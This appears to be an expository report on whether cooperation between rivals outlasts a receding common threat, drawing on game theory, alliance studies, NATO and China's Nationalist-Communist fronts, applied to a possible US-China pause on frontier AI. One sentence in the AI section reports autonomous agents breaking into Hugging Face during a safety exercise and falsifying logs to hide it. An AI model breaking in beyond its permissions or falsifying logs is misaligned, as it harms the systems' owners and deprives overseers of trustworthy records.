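# Cooperation between rivals after a common enemy recedes

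## What it means for a common enemy to recede

Rivals sometimes cooperate because they face the same danger. Economists call this the common-enemy effect. In *Common-Enemy Effects*, De Jaegher (2021) counts nature as a possible enemy alongside individuals and groups, since a flood can draw people together as an invader can. This report examines what happens to that cooperation when the danger passes.

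Suppose two hostile governments each stop testing a weapon after an accident that frightened them both. Five years pass without another accident. Either government might now gain an advantage by resuming tests, and each knows the other could resume, perhaps in secret. Whether the halt continues depends on how much of the old fear is left, what each government expects of the other, and whether anything besides fear now sustains it.

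### Threats, rivals and restraint

A common threat is a danger that two rivals both expect to harm them. It may be an enemy power, such as Napoleonic France, or something nobody intends, such as an accidental nuclear war.

The difference affects how hard it is to cooperate. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012), in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, built a small game to show why. Two defenders share a resource worth V to each of them, and each can give up C to guard its own side. If the single attack lands on an unguarded side, both lose the resource. C is more than half of V but less than all of it; say V is 10 and C is 6. When the attack comes from nature and hits a side at random, a defender who quits while the other stands guard still keeps the resource half the time. That is worth 5 on average, while guarding too would leave it with 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both quit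 and end with nothing, though each would have had 4 if both had guarded.

An intelligent attacker always hits the unguarded side, so quitting yields 0 instead of 4, and two defenders who trust each other to stand guard have no reason to stop. Trust still matters, because a defender who guards alone loses 6 and gains nothing. An intelligent enemy therefore makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Against a natural hazard, the temptation to shirk grows with the number of defenders, since each is less likely to be struck. However, the game has only one round. Real rivals meet again and can answer a betrayal, so they may still be able to cooperate against a hazard.

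Rivals are parties that expect to keep competing once the danger has passed. They may be states, movements within one country, or companies. They have reason to watch each other's strength even while they work together. Members of early military alliances, according to the book *Why NATO Endures*, often saw one another as "temporary accomplices and future rivals". A common threat need not turn rivals into friends. At the Geneva summit of 1985, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help the United States against an attack by aliens, and a puzzled Gorbachev agreed that it would. The exchange may have warmed relations a little, according to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, but it did not settle the two governments' disputes.

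Restraint means not doing something one could do and might profit from, on condition that the rival does the same. A state that stays at home because it is too weak to attack is not showing restraint. In *From Balance to Concert*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1985) draws a similar contrast between two ways in which great powers have limited their conflicts. In an ordinary balance of power, opposition from other states keeps each state in check. Under the Concert of Europe, the system by which the great powers managed their disputes after the defeat of Napoleon, states passed up chances to exploit one another's temporary weakness because they expected the others to do likewise. The two conditions can look the same from outside for years, until one state has a chance to exploit another and must choose whether to take it.

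### Alliance and mutual restraint

Allies act together against an outsider, whereas partners in mutual restraint each refrain from something to protect themselves from one another. The political scientist John Duffield emphasizes this distinction in *Alliances* (2012), a survey of the scholarship. He objects that loose definitions of alliance cover almost any security arrangement between states. He prefers Glenn Snyder's definition, in which allies pool military strength against a common enemy, "not to protect alliance members from each other". Arms control agreements, by contrast, are meant to make the participants safer from one another.

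Parties that are far from being allies can still show restraint toward each other. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who helped to found the theory of arms control around 1960, built it on the possibility of "cooperation even between potential enemies". Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, says the field's fundamental postulate is that hostile states almost always share some important military interests. He points out that even in the Second World War the two sides held back from using poison gas against each other, although miscalculation may have been part of the reason.

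Most of the famous examples of cooperation against a common enemy are alliances, whereas an agreement to limit advanced AI would be a case of mutual restraint. The lessons of alliances apply only in part, because the two arrangements fail differently. An alliance that loses its enemy has nothing left to do, and its members can drift apart without either wronging the other. When the danger behind an agreement of restraint fades, each side can still do what the agreement forbids, and a rival that does it first may gain a lead. Allies also welcome each other's strength while the enemy remains, but under an agreement of restraint, the other side's strength is part of what each side fears. Compliance is also harder to check, because a government can see whether its ally's promised troops have arrived, but a government that promises not to build something has to convince its rival that it isn't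 building it.

Some arrangements are of both kinds. The Concert of Europe grew out of the coalition that beat Napoleon, and according to Jervis, the victors brought France back into their system partly to keep restraining it. The victors were cooperating against a possible enemy while also holding back from exploiting one another.

### Four ways a threat recedes

A threat may be defeated, as when Japan's surrender in 1945 removed the enemy that had pushed China's Nationalists and Communists into a common front. Defeat is the clearest case because both partners see it at once and cannot doubt it.

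A threat may be contained, meaning that it still exists but the defences against it seem to be working. The nuclear arsenals that terrified Washington and Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were larger ten years later, but by then the two governments had developed some ways to manage the danger. Restraint may itself be what keeps a contained threat in check, so a government that relaxes because nothing has gone wrong could bring the danger back.

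New evidence may persuade people that a threat is smaller than they had thought. In the 1970s biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments, then loosened their rules as they gained experience with the technique. Neighbours may likewise come to fear an enemy state less even though it is as strong as before. Duffield explains that, on one influential theory, the danger a state poses depends on its nearness, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as its total power. Partners can easily disagree about such evidence. One may accept it while the other remains frightened or suspects that the first accepted it because it wanted to resume what they had paused.

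A common enemy can also recede because people forget it. Jervis argues that the Concert of Europe decayed partly because memories of the Napoleonic Wars faded and a generation with no experience of them came to power. Forgetting lessens the fear but not the danger, so partners may abandon restraint that still protects them.

These processes overlap in practice. Jervis also expects the victors' fear of a beaten state to fade over time unless that state keeps giving them cause for alarm, so defeat, reassurance and forgetting may all affect the same coalition within a few decades.

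A shift of power between partners is different from a fading threat, though accounts of broken partnerships often conflate the two. One partner can grow faster than the other while the threat stays as large as ever. Duffield's survey distinguishes alliances that lose their purpose because the adversary declines from those that break because one member has become so strong that the others begin to guard against it. In January 1941, Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in China while Japan still occupied much of the country, so Japan's defeat four years later could not have caused the attack.

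Major wars make it hard to separate the loss of an enemy from a shift in the partners' relative strength, because they cause both at once. By Duffield's count, only two of roughly 40 alliances formed before 1870 outlived the wars of German unification, and only two of those standing before the First World War survived it. These counts cannot show whether the partners parted because the enemy had gone or because one of them had grown stronger than the rest. The order of events is a better guide. If the partners fall out while the enemy is still dangerous, the receding threat is at most part of the explanation, and only because they expected it. Walt (1997), in *Why alliances endure or collapse*, lists two other causes besides changed perceptions of threat: members find other means of protecting themselves, or they come to doubt a partner's reliability.

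### What would count as lasting

Durability is the capacity of cooperation to continue after the threat behind it has receded. The simplest measure is how long the cooperation lasts. According to Duffield, defensive alliances between 1815 and 2003 lasted 13.4 years on average, with a standard deviation of 13.1 years, so the average is a poor guide to how long any single alliance will last. Alliances have also come to last longer. Those from 1815 to 1865 averaged 8.7 years, and those from 1945 to 1995 averaged 17.7. The final figure for the later group will be higher, because more than a third of its purely defensive alliances were still running in 2003.

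These averages count from the start of an alliance, but the effect of a receding threat has to be measured from when the threat recedes. NATO, the Western alliance formed in 1949 against the Soviet Union, faced that enemy for its first four decades, so the years after the Soviet collapse in 1991 show how well it lasts without that enemy. The Concert of Europe is easier to time because it began after Napoleon's defeat.

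The length of cooperation alone can mislead, because cooperation may weaken long before it ends. Jervis dates the Concert of Europe, which followed Napoleon's defeat, from 1815 to 1854, but adds that its strongest form lasted only until 1822. He finds only two other periods that resemble the Concert, 1919 to 1920 and 1945 to 1946, and allows that neither may have been a real concert.

A treaty can also survive as a text that nobody acts on. After the Cold War, some scholars expected NATO to become ineffectual without a Soviet Union to face, even if it survived on paper. Duffield judged those forecasts premature at the least, since by 2012 the alliance had taken in 12 new members and had fought in Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya. But it had done so for new purposes, and some scholars argue that it had stopped being an alliance and become another kind of security institution.

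Whether cooperation lasts after a common enemy recedes depends on the standard used. Under a strict standard, the partners must keep the original bargain. A looser standard accepts a new bargain between them, whether for the same end or a different one. The loosest requires only that they remain at peace. The United States and the Soviet Union met the loosest standard after 1945 because they never fought each other in open war, but they failed the strict one because most of their wartime cooperation ended within two years.

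The right standard depends on what the cooperation was for. If partners came together to win a war, peace afterwards may be all anyone could reasonably ask. Peace is not enough when partners agreed not to build a dangerous weapon, because the danger returns if either of them builds it, whether or not they are on good terms. Restraint is worth keeping only while the danger, or a fair chance of it, remains. If the biologists of the 1970s were right that the hazard was smaller than they had feared, keeping every early rule would have hindered research without improving safety.

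### The question for advanced AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Loss of control would mean that such a system acted against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they could not stop it. Lesser incidents have already happened. In 2026, according to VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The danger is hard to classify as an enemy or a hazard, because an accident does not choose its target, but an agent that searches for weak defences behaves more like De Jaegher and Hoyer's attacker. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this commits neither country to build less. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from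 US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If a worse incident did frighten both governments into a moratorium, or temporary halt, on training more capable systems, better safeguards might then contain the danger, further tests might make it look smaller, or leaders might stop thinking about it after a few quiet years. Each government would have to decide whether to keep holding back, and one might by then be much better placed to restart than the other.

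## The argument that cooperation ends with the threat

Many scholars of international politics would expect both governments to give up the moratorium. On their view, cooperation between rivals lasts only as long as the danger that produced it. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. While a common threat lasts, falling out costs each partner dearly, because each must then face the danger without the other.
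2. When the threat recedes, that cost falls.
3. No other gain from cooperating takes its place.
4. Leaving is cheap.

If all four premises are true, each partner soon does better alone and the cooperation ends. Critics mostly accept that partners lose less by quarrelling once the threat recedes. They doubt that the partners have nothing else to gain by staying together, or that they can leave without losing much.

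### Wolfers, Riker and Walt

The political scientist Arnold Wolfers gave the shortest version of the argument in 1968, writing that "alliances break up when the common danger lessens or disappears". Davis quotes this line among several others in *Victims of Success* to show how widely scholars had accepted the idea. Wolfers states the first two premises and assumes the others.

William Riker reached the same conclusion in 1962 with a different argument. He treated total war as a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gains are the other's losses, so a winning coalition's gains come from the losers. If two powers defeat a third and divide its territory, no losers remain, and each winner can gain only at the other's expense. Riker therefore called a coalition of everyone "worthless", and he expected the winners to quarrel until the coalition shrank and there were losers again. He looked at diplomacy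 after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945 and concluded that the coalitions that win total wars "do not long survive victory".

This reasoning works only if politics stays zero-sum after the fighting stops. Riker assumed it would for a while, because the winners would keep the habits of thought they formed during the war. But if former allies can all gain from peace or trade, a coalition of everyone can still benefit its members. Riker's historical cases are also weaker than he thought. The victors of 1815 renewed their alliance that November, and Davis, who re-examined the winning coalitions from 1814 to 1945, found that only the last one broke up roughly as the theory predicts.

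Walt comes closest to stating all four premises. He assumes that every alliance requires its members to give something up, usually some freedom of action, so a state will accept this only while it gets something useful in return. When the enemy weakens, the members need one another less. Walt considers alliances made for attack especially fragile, because defeating the target leaves the partners with no shared purpose and with spoils to divide. Prussia's alliance with Italy in 1866 lasted a few weeks. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece beat Turkey together in May 1913 and were fighting one another within days.

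However, Walt doesn't think the last two premises always hold. He lists several things that can keep an alliance going after its enemy has gone. A dominant member may pay more than its share or punish those who try to leave. A state with many allies may keep a useless one so that the others don't doubt its word. Officials and lobby groups may have careers or money that depend on the alliance. The alliance may own equipment and procedures that are still useful, or its members may have come to think of themselves as one community. The argument is therefore best read as a claim about what happens when none of these is strong enough to keep the alliance going.

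### The threat in a repeated game

A repeated game shows how much of the work the threat does. Two partners deal with each other year after year, and each year each of them either cooperates or defects, meaning that it breaks the arrangement. Each year brings a partner one of four payoffs:

- R is the reward each gets when both cooperate.
- T is the temptation, which a partner gets by defecting while the other cooperates.
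- P is the punishment each gets when both defect.
- S is the sucker's payoff, which a partner gets by cooperating while the other defects.

The weight a partner places on the future, w, is a number between 0 and 1. A payoff next year counts for w times as much as the same payoff now. A partner has a high w if it is patient or expects to go on dealing with the other for a long time.

Suppose each partner cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for good. A partner that never defects first receives R every year, which is worth R + wR + w²R and so on, or R/(1 − w) in total. A partner that defects receives T once and P every year afterwards, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both totals by 1 − w and rearranging shows that cooperation pays at least as well as defection when

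w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Let T = 5, R = 3 and S = −6. While a dangerous enemy is near, partners who fall out both suffer badly, so let P = −5. The threshold is then 2/10, or 0.2, so even rather impatient partners will cooperate. When the threat recedes, falling out is only disappointing, so let P = 1. The threshold rises to 2/4, or 0.5.

A partner with w = 0.4 cooperates while the threat lasts and defects once it has receded. Cooperating is worth 5 to it in either case, but the value of defecting rises from about 1.7 to about 5.7 when the threat recedes. A partner with w = 0.6 keeps cooperating even without the threat, because cooperation is worth 7.5 to it and defection only 6.5. In this example, a receding threat ends cooperation only if at least one partner's w lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Wolfers's sentence leaves out this condition. Neighbouring great powers that expect to face each other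 for generations may well have a w above 0.5, though a leader who worries mainly about the next election may not.

The other two premises also have a place in the formula. If the partners find a new joint gain, R goes up. If leaving carries a price, such as lost trade or a damaged reputation, the defector collects less than T. Either change can make up for the lost threat:

| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest w that sustains cooperation |
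|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 5 | 3 | −5 | 0.2 |
| Threat recedes | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Threat recedes, new joint gain of 1.2 a year | 5 | 4.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Threat recedes, leaving costs 1.5 once | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |

S doesn't appear in the formula because the partner that defects first never receives it, but it matters when a partner suspects that the other is about to leave. While the enemy is near, a partner that cooperates alone for a year is only 1 worse off than if both had defected (−6 against −5). After the threat recedes, it is 7 worse off (−6 against 1). Partners who could still work together may therefore stop cooperating because of a rumour, since each will defect if it expects the other to.

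The formula also assumes that the other partner notices a defection within a year. If noticing takes two years, the defector collects T twice before the punishment starts, so w² rather than w has to reach the fraction. The thresholds for w rise to about 0.45 with the threat and 0.71 without it. This matters most for agreements of restraint, because their breaches are harder to see.

Partners can also misjudge P. If their restraint is keeping a hazard small, P may still be −5. A government that thinks the threshold has risen to 0.5 when it is still 0.2 may leave an agreement it would have done better to keep.

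### What the records of alliances show

Political scientists have compiled long lists of alliances and worked out what makes them end sooner. They cannot observe w or the payoffs, so they test the argument indirectly by asking whether alliances break up earlier when the members' enemies grow weaker or less hostile.

Bennett, in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (1997), applied a hazard model to 207 alliances to estimate the risk that an alliance still in force would end in the next period, and how that risk varied with circumstances. The argument from threat corresponds to what Bennett calls the capability-aggregation model, in which states ally to pool their strength against an enemy. This model did poorly, because although one of its hypotheses received some support, another variable had a significant effect in the opposite direction to the one it predicts. Bennett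 had more success with explanations from domestic politics and with the idea that a weak state trades some of its autonomy for a strong state's protection. He also found that alliances became more likely to dissolve the longer they had lasted, which is hard to reconcile with the view that habits and institutions strengthen alliances over time.

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, suspected that earlier researchers had asked the wrong question. Bennett had looked for changes within five-year periods, whereas Leeds and Savun compared each year of an alliance with the year its members signed it. They followed 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989, and recorded when and how each one ended. In 34% of cases one member broke the terms, and in 25% the members replaced the treaty with one that carried different obligations. Another 16% ran to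 their scheduled end, and 11% ended because an outside power had ended a member's independence. The rest were still in force or had been replaced by a treaty with the same obligations.

Leeds and Savun measured the threat to each alliance member by adding up the strength of the neighbours and great powers it might have to fight, excluding its allies and states with similar foreign policies. They counted the threat as reduced if this total had fallen by more than 30% for either member since the alliance began. In any given year, a reduced threat raised the risk that the members would break or renegotiate their alliance early by 62%. A change of more than 10% in either member's share of world power raised the risk by 88%, and a change in either member's political institutions raised it by 53%.

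These results modestly favour the argument. When Leeds and Savun tried cut-offs between 10% and 50% instead of 30%, the estimated effect stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant, and they describe their measure of threat as approximate and probably very noisy. When the threat fell, the risk of renegotiation rose by about two-thirds, and the risk that a member would break the terms rose by a little over a third, though the second increase could easily have been chance. The estimates are too imprecise to prove a difference between the two, but they suggest that allies who lose an enemy revise their bargain at least as readily as they break it. An alliance that renegotiates meets only the looser of the previous section's two standards of durability.

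Leeds and Savun also found some support for the idea that other gains can hold allies together. The risk that a member would break a treaty was 62% lower if the treaty included nonmilitary cooperation, such as trade. But the risk was about twice as high in alliances with the most peacetime military coordination as in those with none, and Leeds and Savun have no firm explanation for this. They also warn that states choose the terms of their own treaties, so friendly governments may be more likely to add trade clauses and to keep their promises anyway.

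Average alliance lifespans are a poor substitute for this kind of analysis, although writers often cite them. In *American Alliances and the Long Peace*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the political scientist Scott Wolford puts the average at about eleven years. Leeds and Savun give 9.3 years for the alliances in their sample that had ended, though the averages they list for each kind of ending imply about 10.6. Duffield's figure for defensive alliances was 13.4 years. The figures differ partly because they are based on different lists of alliances. A short life does not mean that anyone broke a promise. In Leeds and Savun's sample, the alliances that ran to their scheduled end were the shortest-lived, at 7.9 years on average, because many of them had done what the members wanted.

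Leeds and Savun also excluded treaties in which states promised only not to attack each other, reasoning that such treaties probably end for the same reasons peace does. Those treaties are the most similar to mutual restraint, so the 62% figure may not apply to rivals who had promised to hold back.

### NATO after 1991

NATO seemed to offer a clean test, because its main enemy disappeared without a war. Some scholars forecast its decline. John Mearsheimer argued in 1990 that, without the Soviet threat and the American presence, Western European states would fear one another again, as they had for centuries. Kenneth Waltz called the alliance "a disappearing thing". In 1997 Walt granted that it was thriving for the moment but expected growing strain. He doubted that Americans would keep paying for a military that accounted for nearly 35% of the world's defence spending, and he noted that the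 generation shaped by the Cold War was leaving politics.

NATO grew instead of collapsing. Defenders of the forecasts could reply that the collapse is only late, since Waltz gave no date. Davis rejects the same kind of reply about war-winning coalitions, because if a theory doesn't explain the delay, its defenders can call any survival a lag. His objection also applies to NATO. It is more useful to ask which of the forecasts' premises failed.

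The threat did not recede completely. Duffield points out that Russia still had continental Europe's strongest army and by far its largest nuclear arsenal, and nobody could be sure how it would behave. New dangers also appeared, first the Balkan wars and then terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the allies invoked the treaty's promise of mutual defence for the first time. In the game, these dangers would keep P from rising as far as the forecasters expected.

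The members also had other reasons to stay. The leaders of newly reunified Germany valued the alliance as a way to reassure their neighbours. Walt adds that European governments wanted to keep the United States on the continent, and that Washington wanted to shape the order that followed the Cold War.

Celeste Wallander and Robert McCalla both argued that NATO's institutions gave members reasons to stay, but they emphasised different reasons. Wallander stressed assets that members could adapt to new uses. Over forty years, NATO had built a joint command, planning staffs and shared equipment, and keeping these cost governments less than replacing them would have. Walt makes a similar point, noting that the 1991 Gulf War depended on NATO assets even though it was fought outside the alliance. McCalla focused more on officials whose jobs depend on the organisation. They can resist change, insist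 that the organisation is still needed, or propose new missions to keep member governments interested.

Duffield finds Wallander's explanation the stronger of the two. NATO employed more than 5,000 civilians, but he sees little evidence that they much influenced members' decisions, and the main decisions matched interests the governments already had. The joint command, by contrast, made possible operations in Bosnia and Afghanistan that a new coalition would have struggled to mount. Duffield doubts that either the command or the new dangers would have been enough without the other. The command therefore helps explain why the allies kept cooperating when they had a task, but it is weaker evidence of what they would have done without one. Walt warns that regular meetings can make an alliance look healthy long after its members' interests have diverged, and that the members may discover this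 only when they need the alliance.

The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with its Eastern European satellites, was like NATO a formal organisation led by a single superpower, but its members dissolved it at the earliest opportunity. Rafferty (2000), in *Alliances as Institutions*, explains the difference by whether an alliance serves its members well and whether they feel some loyalty to it. An alliance with both expands into new tasks, as NATO did. One that serves its members well but inspires no loyalty carries on unchanged. Members who are loyal but poorly served trim the alliance's tasks rather than abandon it, and those who are neither loyal nor well served dissolve it.

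The fates of NATO and the Warsaw Pact are hard to reconcile with the idea that a common enemy holds allies together. NATO survived the collapse of its enemy, and the Warsaw Pact fell apart even though its official enemy was as strong as ever. Moscow had controlled its allies by force, overthrowing governments in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Once it stopped doing so, leaving became much less risky, and the Eastern Europeans left. The risk of leaving and the members' own wishes explain these two cases better than the presence of an enemy does.

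### Why NATO is weak evidence about rivals

NATO doesn't show that rivals can go on cooperating without a common enemy, because its members were mostly friends. Thies argues in *Why NATO Endures* that they are almost all democracies that want one another to grow stronger, unlike the wary allies of earlier times. Leeds and Savun's figures suggest that shared democracy matters for alliances in general, since the risk that a member would break an alliance was 55% lower when both members were democracies than when neither was.

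In the repeated game, friendship lowers T. Belgium, for example, has little to gain by taking advantage of Denmark. If T is no greater than R, neither side gains by defecting, and the threshold falls to zero whether or not there is an enemy. NATO's survival is therefore weak evidence about partners who would profit from a lead over each other, such as two governments holding back from the same weapon.

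NATO also had one member far stronger than the rest. Walt argues that a dominant member can hold an alliance together by paying more than its share, as long as it has the means and the will. Leeds and Savun found that the risk of violation was 59% lower in alliances between a major and a minor power than in those between states of similar rank.

France and Germany are a closer test, since they had fought three wars in seventy years. Wolford credits the American alliances with much of the calm between them. American protection gave West Germany less reason to rearm on its old scale, so its former enemies could trust it more easily. But that protection survived the Soviet collapse, so France and Germany never had to cooperate without it. Duffield warns that NATO has so many unusual features that attempts to generalise from it are likely to mislead. American protection may be the most important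 of these features, because two rival great powers have no stronger state to protect each of them from the other.

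## Partners who break before the enemy is beaten: China, 1923–1946

When partners expect to fight each other after victory, their cooperation may unravel earlier, because each would rather choose the moment of the break than be caught out by the other. China's Nationalists and Communists were partners twice, against warlords in the 1920s and against Japan from 1937. Both times, Nationalist troops attacked the Communists before the common enemy was beaten.

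### Reasoning back from the last year

Suppose two partners know that their enemy will fall at the end of year five, and that they will then fight each other no matter how they have behaved. While the enemy is near, the payoffs are the same as in the earlier repeated game.

1. In year five, neither partner has any later cooperation to protect. Breaking brings 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and −5 instead of −6 if it doesn't, so both break.
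2. In year four, each knows that the other will break next year in any case. Loyalty now earns nothing later, so the same comparison holds and both break.
3. The same is true of year three, then year two, then year one.

Partners who reason like this never cooperate, so they lose 5 a year for five years when they could have gained 3 a year.

Most people don't reason this far back, at least not at first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 players and ran a new one. Players gradually learned to cooperate up to a chosen round if the other player did too, and to defect after that. Those who had played more games defected earlier, as backward reasoning predicts. But the change was slow, and simulations suggested that some cooperation could survive long experience where the payoffs favoured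 it.

The reasoning also requires a last year that both sides know. If a war may always go on for another year, there is no final year to reason back from, and a partner that breaks now may face the consequences later. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games of fixed length with games of the same expected length that a roll of a die could end after any round. Players cooperated more when they didn't know which round would be the last. They cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games and 38% of the time when there was a three-in-four chance of another round. Dal Bó also tested two sets of payoffs with an even chance of another round. By the threshold formula, cooperation needs a chance of at least 0.54 under the first set and 0.45 under the second, so it should be stable only under the second. Both players cooperated in less than 3% of cases under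 the first set and in almost 19% under the second.

The two sides may also have different information about when the end will come. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) describes an experiment in which one player learned the true number of rounds and the other was told a number five too low. Neither could be sure what the other believed, and many players kept cooperating.

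Uncertainty about when an alliance will end does less to keep partners loyal when a surprise attack brings a lasting advantage. Suppose striking first is worth an extra 10 in the war that follows, raising the payoff for breaking from 5 to 15. A partner that cares about next year as much as this one will then stay loyal only if it sees at least a 60% chance that the alliance will last another year, up from 20%.

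### The Shanghai purge of 1927

In 1923 the Nationalists, whose base was in the far south, agreed to accept Soviet help and to let members of the small Communist Party join their party. Their common enemies were the warlords, generals who had divided China among themselves. In *The Northern Expedition*, Donald Jordan describes the movement against them as a loose coalition of educated Chinese with different ideologies but one goal. In July 1926 the Nationalist army set out from Guangdong under Chiang Kai-shek to reunify the country.

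By December 1926 the left wing of the Nationalist party had set up a government in Wuhan, on the middle Yangtze. In late March 1927 the army entered Shanghai and then Nanjing. On 12 April Chiang turned on the Communists and their labour unions in Shanghai, while warlords still held Beijing, which the Nationalists did not take until June 1928. Harold Isaacs writes in *The Tragedy of the Chinese Revolution* that machine guns opened fire across the city after a bugle call at four in the morning, and that the Chinese and foreign authorities had known of the plan since midnight.

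Several thousand people died in the city, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chiang Kai-shek Purges Communists*. The killing spread well beyond it and became known as the White Terror. Hans van de Ven, a historian of the expedition, estimates that it killed many thousands of Communists and tens of thousands of others.

Chiang had several reasons to purge the Communists before he reached Beijing. They were gaining strength with each advance. Between October 1926 and March 1927, Communist organisers led three armed uprisings of Shanghai workers to help the approaching army, and Chiang felt threatened by their growing strength, according to Chiculture, a Hong Kong site on Chinese history. He was also competing with the Wuhan government for control of his own party. The purge secured his leadership and let the expedition continue under him, according to Sinica Podcast's *This Week in China's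 History*.

Chiang also found new partners in Shanghai. Business interests, gangsters and foreigners in the city joined in the crackdown, so he needed Communist help less than he had in Guangdong. He could also still count on surprise. Soviet leaders, who guided the Chinese Communists, wanted to preserve the alliance and had decided at the end of March to make concessions to him. As late as 10 April, Isaacs notes, the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda* was still calling for unity. If Chiang had waited until the warlords were beaten, the Communists would have had more reason to expect an attack.

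This largely fits unravelling, but the approach of victory cannot explain all of it. A group of senior Nationalists had demanded a purge in November 1925, eight months before the army set out. The Wuhan government faced the same warlords and the same likely date of victory as Chiang, yet it kept its Communist partners until July. Chiang had more to fear from the Communists than Wuhan did, and more help in attacking them.

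It is also unclear how far the Communists expected the break. Afterwards the leaders of the Communist International, Moscow's organisation of foreign Communist parties, said they had foreseen the "inevitable departure of the bourgeoisie" from the alliance. Leon Trotsky, by then an opponent of Stalin's leadership, ridiculed the claim, saying it would surprise the workers of Shanghai. If the International's leaders did expect the break, they had done little to prepare the people who would suffer from it.

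Sinica Podcast cites an estimate that only 10,000 of 60,000 Communists survived 1927. Many of the survivors fled to remote rural areas, where Mao Zedong's idea of a peasant revolution gained support. Chiang's early strike won him the campaign against the warlords but did not destroy the Communists, whom he had feared as partners.

### An unwritten bargain against Japan

For the next decade the two parties fought each other, even after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. *How the War with Japan Saved the Chinese Communist Party*, by the historian Iwatani Nobu, describes how close the Communists came to defeat. Their forces had once numbered about 300,000. By January 1935, during the retreat known as the Long March, the main army was down to about 10,000.

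Chiang had sent the general Zhang Xueliang to destroy the Communists, but Zhang wanted to fight Japan instead. In April 1936 he and the Communists secretly agreed not to attack each other. On 12 December his bodyguards and those of another general seized Chiang, who had come to Xi'an to direct the campaign himself. Stalin wanted a united China under Chiang as a barrier to Japan, so Moscow told the Communists to settle the matter peacefully. Chiang went free on 25 December after a verbal agreement that he would stop his campaign and the Communists would put their forces under his government's command.

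Neither side fully carried out its part. The Nationalists never paid the Communists as much as they had promised, and the Communists never considered handing over their army. Iwatani thinks the alliance was in serious doubt until full-scale war with Japan began on 7 July 1937. Chiang then made concessions as the danger grew. He at first refused to let Communist troops keep their own commanders but gave way at the end of July, and in September he announced the Second United Front in words the Communists had drafted. A joint committee was to decide by the end of the year which regions the Communists would control and how much money they would receive, but the Nationalists began to stall once they saw that no concession would bring the Soviet Union into the war.

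The Communists had learned in 1927 how much damage a sudden break could do, and Mao deeply distrusted Chiang. Once Chiang had promised them legal status, they largely stopped fighting open battles against Japan and turned to guerrilla war in the mountains. This let them save their strength for fighting the Nationalists and recruit behind Japanese lines. Party membership rose from about 30,000 at the start of the war to some 800,000 by 1940, and the army grew to about 500,000. The alliance had saved the Communists and was now making them a more dangerous opponent for Chiang.

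### The New Fourth Army incident

The New Fourth Army was one of two Communist forces that formally belonged to the Nationalist army. It consisted of guerrillas who had stayed in the south during the Long March. It operated in the Yangtze valley, a far richer region than the Communists' northern base. In October 1940, Nationalist troops tried to take the town of Huangqiao from the Communists. More than 10,000 Nationalists died, according to The China Project's *The New Fourth Army Incident*. On 9 December, Chiang ordered the Communist units still south of the Yangtze to move north of it by the end of the year.

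The China Project, drawing on the historian Gregor Benton, gives three reasons for Chiang's order that the Communists move north. He wanted to end clashes between armies whose territories overlapped, to wear the Communists out against Japan, and to get them away from Nanjing, which he expected to be his capital again after the war. The last reason assumed victory, although Chiang ordered the Communists to move rather than to disband.

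About 9,000 troops set out on 4 January 1941 under Ye Ting and his deputy, Xiang Ying. Near Maolin, Nationalist forces about ten times as large surrounded and destroyed them. Benton's first account, *The South Anhui Incident* (1986), emphasises that Chiang and the Communist leaders in Yan'an both wanted Xiang in the north. Xiang delayed because he did not want to give up his independent base. He also favoured closer cooperation with the Nationalists than most Communists did, so the attack removed one of the commanders most committed to the alliance. Units that had obeyed Yan'an and gone north had routed Nationalist armies there, and Chiang crushed Xiang's column partly in retaliation.

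Benton (1992), in *Maogate at Maolin?*, defended Xiang against the Communist historians who blamed him. On 21 November, the Communist leaders in Yan'an had told the commanders that they could delay for one or two months. A Nationalist staff officer recalled agreeing on a route through the area, though the Nationalist commander had withdrawn his consent by late December. In a copy of a message dated 23 December, the leaders in Yan'an order the march through Maolin, but nobody has found the original, and most Chinese scholars reject the copy. Benton thinks that the leaders probably knew the route and did not object. If he is right, they were at least trying to carry out a move that Chiang had demanded, and it went wrong partly because each side kept changing its instructions.

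Lai (2013), in *A War Within a War*, starts earlier and places responsibility with more senior leaders. He argues that Stalin's fear of the West led Mao to launch limited pre-emptive offensives against the Nationalists in 1939 and 1940, and that both men misread Chiang. The two accounts are compatible, since in both of them Communist attacks north of the river come before Chiang's retaliation. Benton better explains why this column was still in the south in January, while Lai better explains why the Nationalists and Communists were already fighting.

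Of the two accounts, Lai's comes closer to describing unravelling, because in it the Communists struck first out of fear. But he traces that fear to Moscow's suspicions, and it had little to do with an approaching victory. In 1940 Japan occupied much of China, the United States was not yet at war, and nobody could have said which year would be the last and reasoned back from it. The expected civil war made each side more suspicious of what the other held, and a dispute over territory then escalated.

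The casualty figures differ partly because they count different things. Lai says about 9,000 Communist soldiers died. The China Project gives 9,000 as the size of the whole column and says the Nationalists killed or captured 7,000 of them. Benton says only that the Communists lost several thousand. Lai's figure is hard to accept as a count of the dead, because it would leave almost no survivors, and Benton cites several survivors' testimony. Lai also calls the incident the largest clash between the two parties during the war, which is doubtful if more than 10,000 Nationalists died at Huangqiao.

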